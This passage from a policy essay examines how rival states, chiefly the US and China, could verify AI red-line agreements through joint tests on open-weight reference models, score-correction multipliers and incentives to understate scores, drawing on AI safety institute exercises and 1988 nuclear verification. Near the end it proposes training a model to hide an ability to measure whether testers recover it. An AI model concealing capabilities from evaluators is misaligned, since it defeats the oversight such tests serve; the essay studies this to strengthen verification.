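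In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China, and began reviewing them case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must check samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. The United States already asks for some openness in return for chips, but only about the buyer and its customers, not about AI models.

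According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had placed few orders as they tried to develop their own. If he is right, the chip is worth less to China as compensation than American critics of the sales might suppose. A newer chip would be worth more to China, but would also reduce the US lead by more.

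On 16 November the bureau restricted remote access as well. The new rule requires exporters to get a licence before supplying covered chips to any data centre in the world if they know it gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips (in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

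These two policies suit a testing agreement poorly, because Washington has opened a route for selling chips, which it could not take back after a breach, and tightened control of rented computing power, which it could cut off. A licence for rented computing power that lapsed every three months unless both states completed their tests would be much safer compensation than chips. The bureau could in principle grant such a licence under the new rule, but no official has proposed it.

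Politics makes any larger offer unlikely for now. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told Fox News the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Chips did not come up in his opening remarks to Xi in Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reports that on 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked for four bills on chip controls and related technology to be included in the annual defence legislation. Trump's party had just lost both chambers of Congress, and an analyst told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he promised.

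Bessent also kept the two subjects apart, telling CNBC that the understanding on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and defending the chip restrictions in the same interview. The record up to November 2026 suggests that Washington will offer tariff relief, temporary suspensions of rules and older chips to ease trade tensions. It has not publicly offered any of them in return for access to a Chinese model.

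## Joint tests on a reference model

Unequal terms and compensation both depend on how well each state's team can elicit a model's capabilities, and two governments that have never tested the same model would have to guess at this. They could reduce the guesswork by first testing a reference model, one that both may test freely because neither has anything in it to protect. The simplest choice is a model with public weights. Both teams give it the same tasks, and the scores they get show how their skill compares before either state opens its own systems.

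A reference test could still reveal that one state's team is weak, and the other state would then know how far it could safely exceed a red line. The two states should therefore agree beforehand to use the results to correct later scores.

### The procedure

A reference test could have six steps:

1. The states choose a model and a set of tasks.
2. They fix a budget for each team.
3. Each team elicits the model's best performance separately, on its own computers.
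4. Each team seals its score, and then they exchange scores.
5. The states decide how much of their methods to disclose.
6. They repeat the test as methods improve.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro would be reasonable reference models for cyberattack tests, because UK AISI has already tested both and the two states could compare their scores with an outsider's. But Chinese testers probably know these models better, and American testers would have the same advantage with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Testing a model from each country, and perhaps Mistral Large from France, would show how much familiarity matters.

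The tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. If nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails, good and bad teams get similar scores. The tasks should also cover the same subject as the red line, since a team that is good at eliciting a model's hacking skills may be poor at eliciting its biology skills.

The budget should cover attempts, tokens, preparation time and any computing power for further training. The reference test should also give teams the same access that the states will later grant each other. If the states plan to allow only querying but the reference test also allows fine-tuning, a team that is very good at fine-tuning would do better on the reference model than it could on its rival's.

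To seal a score, a team sends its rival a digital fingerprint of the file that holds its scores and test records. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if the file does. Once both sides have the codes, they exchange scores, and either can later check the other's file against its code. This prevents a team from adjusting its score after seeing its rival's, but a team can still plan a false score in advance.

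Each team can disclose anything from a bare score to its full software and records. Sharing everything would help the weaker team most but expose the stronger team's secrets. As a compromise, the teams could disclose only the number of attempts, the tools and the kind of training, and deposit the rest with an institution that both states trust.

### Correcting the weaker team's score

In the example with the red line at 60, the following state has the weaker team, which scored the leading state's model at 56.25 and so missed a breach. Suppose that both teams then test a reference model whose best score is 60. The stronger team recovers 95% and gets 57, while the weaker team recovers 75% and gets 45. (These scores are illustrative, as are the others in the example.)

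Multiplying 56.25 by 57/45 (about 1.27) gives 71.25, which is what the stronger team would have scored on the leading state's model. That is above 60, so the corrected score shows a breach.

Neither team has to know that the reference model could reach 60, because the calculation uses only their two scores. The correction therefore measures relative skill, so if both teams lacked the same technique and scored 45, the multiplier would be 1 and the breach would stay hidden.

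With honest scores, the weaker team would detect a breach once the leading state's model could reach about 63, instead of the 80 calculated earlier. That team would need no deeper access and would learn none of the stronger team's methods, so the leading state would expose no more of its technology. But the leading state would lose the protection its lead in testing had given it, so it would accept the correction only if it valued the agreement more than that protection.

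### Reasons to report a low score

Each state can gain by understating its own team's result. Suppose the weaker team reports 38 instead of 45. The multiplier rises to 1.5, and the team's score of 41.25 on a compliant model is corrected to 61.9. The weaker team's state can then accuse its rival of a breach or demand deeper access. If the stronger team instead reports 45, the multiplier falls to 1, and a breach by its own government goes unnoticed.

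| Reported by the stronger and weaker teams | Multiplier | Model in breach (best 75, weaker team scored 56.25) | Compliant model (best 55, weaker team scored 41.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 and 45, both honest | 1.27 | 71.25: breach found | 52.25: pass |
| 57 and 38 | 1.50 | 84.4: breach found | 61.9: false breach |
| 45 and 45 | 1.00 | 56.25: breach missed | 41.25: pass |
| 45 and 38 | 1.18 | 66.6: breach found | 48.8: pass |

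In the last row both teams understate their scores, and the errors partly cancel. No treaty should count on that.

Overstating a score is harder than understating it. A team that claims 57 can show records of the tasks the model completed, and anyone with the public weights can try to reproduce the results, but there is no way for a team that claims 38 to prove it was unable to do better.

The states can limit the stronger team's understatement by using the highest score that anyone has demonstrated on the reference model. In the example, any score above 48 from a third institute would reveal the breach. This is easier than matching the stronger team, but the institute would need access to the same tasks.

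Understatement by the weaker team needs a different remedy. The team could deposit its software and prompts with the trusted institution, then use the same ones to test its rival's model. The institution could rerun them on the reference model to check that they produce the reported score. The team could still withhold a good method from the reference test, but it would then have to do without that method in the real test or explain where it came from. To make the compliant model appear to be in breach, the team would have to report a reference score below 39.2, so the check would have to catch an understatement of about six points.

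The tested state could also present the reference model and its own model without saying which is which. A team that doesn't know which model it is testing can't choose which one to do badly on. Experienced testers might recognise a public model from its answers, though, so someone would have to retrain it enough to disguise it.

A breach that appears only after a score is corrected should probably lead to another test before any accusation. The states could treat it like a "close" result in the sample schedule, which leads to one deeper test. The weaker team could then gain at most one extra test by understating a score. An extra test could still be valuable to a state that wanted to see more of its rival's technology, so the agreement should limit how often a correction can trigger one.

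### When a correction goes wrong

The multiplier can be misleading even when the scores are honest. Suppose the weaker team learns a new technique after the reference test and now recovers 90% of a model's best score. A compliant model with a best score of 58 would score 52.2, and the old multiplier would raise this to 66.1, wrongly indicating a breach. A team can learn a technique like OpenAI's two settings within days, so the states would need to repeat the reference test shortly before each important inspection.

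The states would also have to choose a correction formula before they saw any results. Multiplying scores fails near the top of the scale, where a score of 85 would become 107.7 out of 100. Comparing odds, meaning successes divided by failures, always gives a result below 100. On the same reference scores, the odds method corrects 56.25 to 67.6 instead of 71.25, and both results reveal the breach. But if the weaker team had scored 48, multiplication would give 60.8 and the odds method 59.9, so the choice of formula would decide whether the model passed.

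Correction also adds uncertainty, because the corrected score combines three measured scores. If each measured score comes from 70 tasks attempted once each, and the errors are independent, the corrected 71.25 has a standard error of up to about 14 points, compared with about 6 for the uncorrected score. Ten times as many tasks would reduce the 14 points to between 4 and 5.

Even a precise multiplier may not apply to another model. The reference model will usually be weaker than the models that matter most, and some methods help strong models more than weak ones. A method that keeps a model's notes organised over a long attack does little for a model that fails at the first step. Testing two or three reference models would give a range of multipliers. If they were 1.27 and 1.10, the weaker team's 56.25 would become 71.25 or 61.9, and the breach would appear either way. A multiplier of 1.05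 would give only 59.1, and the breach would not appear.

### What allied institutes have tried

The closest AI precedents are three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. UK AISI (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined all three in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) and found no later exercise that had been published.

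The newest joint test took place in July 2025, without the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led tests in nine languages of whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Britain led the cyber tests, which the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran on two models identified in the published report only as Model E and Model F.

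The cyber tests used 40 professional-level hacking challenges and 79 easier tasks. The three teams first used the same tools and allowed ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one condition at a time from this baseline, so the exercise compared settings more than it compared teams. The software for the harder challenges came from CAISI, although the United States took no part in the exercise.

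Some changes affected the two models differently. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, significantly reduced Model E's success rate but made no difference to Model F's. Seah and colleagues think this was probably because Model F's other settings already excluded unlikely words. A team that preferred high temperatures would therefore have looked worse than its rival on Model E and just as good on Model F, so a multiplier from one model would have been wrong for the other.

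The models also failed in different ways. Model E reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder challenges, while Model F did so in 19% and often stopped early. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely improved Model E's results, and Seah and colleagues concluded that it was using its tokens on unproductive approaches.

Other changes mattered less than the teams expected. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect on either model. This suggests that some differences between testers would cancel out or not matter, though the result comes from two 2025 models and might not hold for stronger ones. Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

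Scoring can introduce further differences, as the fraud tests show. According to UK AISI, the AI models the institutes used as judges were more lenient than human reviewers and differed from each other. Two rival states would do better to use tasks whose success a computer can check, such as retrieving a hidden password from a network.

The second exercise, in February 2025, varied even less between teams. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Singapore ran the main language tests on Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and Britain ran the cyber tests on Mistral Large. The members agreed on prompts and software for the cyber tests at the start, which saved time when they compared records. Australia and Japan repeated the language tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese to see whether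 a different computing set-up changed the results.

The autumn 2024 pilot came closest to a reference test. American, British and Singaporean teams each tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives each team's scores separately.

| Team | School arithmetic | Reading comprehension | Prompts for the reading test |
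|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, with step-by-step reasoning |
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after corrections | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions only |

On the reading test, the American team spent extra time improving its prompts and scored more than nine points above the British team. The teams deliberately varied their prompts to see how much the wording affected scores, so the ranking is weak evidence of their skill.

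The three teams shared their code and records and found that their arithmetic scores differed because they had unintentionally used different limits on answer length and different methods of extracting answers. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. If the teams had exchanged only sealed scores, they could have mistaken a software fault for a lack of skill.

These results also roughly test whether a multiplier carries over from one set of tasks to another. On the same model, the American score was 1.13 times the British score in reading but only 1.02 times in arithmetic. Singapore scored above Britain in reading, but its first arithmetic score was below Britain's. The arithmetic test was too easy to separate good teams, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much multipliers differ between subjects. It still suggests that a multiplier from one subject should not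 be used to decide whether a model has crossed a red line in another.

### Why results among allies may not apply to rivals

The institutes had no reason to understate their scores, because no red line depended on the results and the teams wanted to find better ways to test. They could also resolve disagreements by showing each other their code, which rivals might refuse to do. The exercises show that several governments can test one model together, but they offer no evidence on whether a government would report honestly when a high score could expose its own violation.

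The joint tests do not show how Chinese testers compare with American ones. A Chinese team could learn something about this by repeating the pilot on its own, since Llama-3.1 405B and the pilot's three benchmarks are public. It could not easily repeat the 2025 cyber tests, because the published account does not name the two models.

Another limitation is how the institutes divided the work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the exercises. This division makes sense among allies who trust the leader's results. In a reference test between rivals, each state would have to run the model itself, because the purpose is to learn what its own team can do.

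### The nuclear explosions of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union compared measuring methods while they were rivals. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's specialists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, first in Nevada in August and then at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September.

The experiment concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Large explosions were easy to detect, but their size was harder to measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains the two methods in dispute. The seismic method measures waves in the ground at distant stations and estimates the yield from their strength, using a formula based on past tests of known size. The American CORRTEX method uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave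 crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield.

The seismic formula had the same problem as a multiplier from a reference model. It came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. At sites with cooler rock, an explosion of the same size produced stronger waves and looked larger. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

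American officials knew they needed a correction for Soviet sites. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Some explosions close to the 150-kiloton limit therefore appeared to exceed it, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, the Soviet results were consistent with the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the incorrect accusations on a failure to allow properly for differences between the sites. A government that deliberately chose a high multiplier for AI tests would run the same risk of making false accusations.

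The two sides joined the experiment for different reasons. The Reagan administration wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX, which it considered more accurate than seismic measurement. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, also described remote seismic estimates as too inaccurate for effective verification. The Soviet government had its own means of monitoring Nevada. *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site*, by Adushkin and An, reports that one station in Kazakhstan could detect American tests as small as 2 to 5 kilotons. A Soviet foreign ministry official later said that Moscow went along with Washington's approach mainly to avoid giving offence while it sought agreements on other weapons.

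van der Vink and Paine suspect a less constructive motive on the American side. CORRTEX works only when the host allows visitors to install a cable beforehand, so it cannot find a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded this as an advantage, because years of work on CORRTEX would delay a complete test ban. Reference tests have a similar weakness. They reveal nothing about hidden models, and a government that opposed any red line could keep asking for more of them.

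CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, as planned. American officials said the test was within the limit, which was possible because CORRTEX was accurate only to about 30%. The treaty's negotiators had also anticipated some overshooting and allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. An AI agreement could usefully include a similar allowance for a model that scores just above a red line.

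Independent seismologists recorded the Soviet explosion at four stations up to about 750 kilometres away and calculated a yield of 118 kilotons using the relation from Nevada (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990, *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*). Outsiders could not compare this with the official yield because the US government refused to publish it, even though Moscow was reportedly willing.

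After the experiment, the two governments completed new verification rules for the treaty, and the US Senate approved ratification in September 1990. Earlier that year, the American report on Soviet compliance had dropped the charge of "likely" violations. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control progress. Relations between the two countries were also improving generally, so the experiment was only one influence.

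The original treaty provided for the two countries to exchange the known yields of some past tests, which would have let each calibrate its formula. But it delayed the exchange until ratification, so the exchange did not take place until June 1988. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid such a delay by holding reference tests before they finish the treaty.

The nuclear teams also had a known answer to calibrate against, because a country can measure the yield of its own bomb from the radioactive debris. AI testers lack one, because no one knows a model's best score. A neutral institute might come closer by measuring an ability in a model, training the model to hide it, and checking whether each team could recover it. That would show how much of a known ability a team can find, though a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to elicit than one nobody has noticed.

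### Testing before there is a treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts is a better example of early preparation. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War began work in Geneva in 1976, studying how countries could share earthquake recordings to detect nuclear tests. The group held large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. In the first, participants mainly exchanged measurements taken from their recordings. In the second, they also exchanged the recordings themselves, and in the third, they ran a trial version of a permanent international data centre. Governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and its monitoring system used many of the group's ideas.

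Earthquakes were excellent reference material because they happen constantly, stations in many countries can record the same one, and no government has to reveal a weapon to study them. Open-weight models have some of the same advantages, although they become outdated, unlike earthquake recordings.

Daley uses the group to argue that joint testing should establish shared technical facts before governments commit to positions on a treaty. He adds that two decades would be too long for AI, and proposes short cycles that might begin with parallel national tests or unofficial ones.

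Unofficial work also came first in the nuclear case. In May 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The agreement came more than two years before the official experiment, while the US government still doubted that seismic methods could work.

American and Chinese AI researchers already have the contacts for something similar. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American research on AI safety. University teams in the two countries could test the same open-weight model, seal their scores and publish the comparison without involving either government's models. The results would be weak evidence of the skill of government testers, who may have better methods and more computing power,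 but they would show whether a multiplier stays roughly the same from one model to the next.
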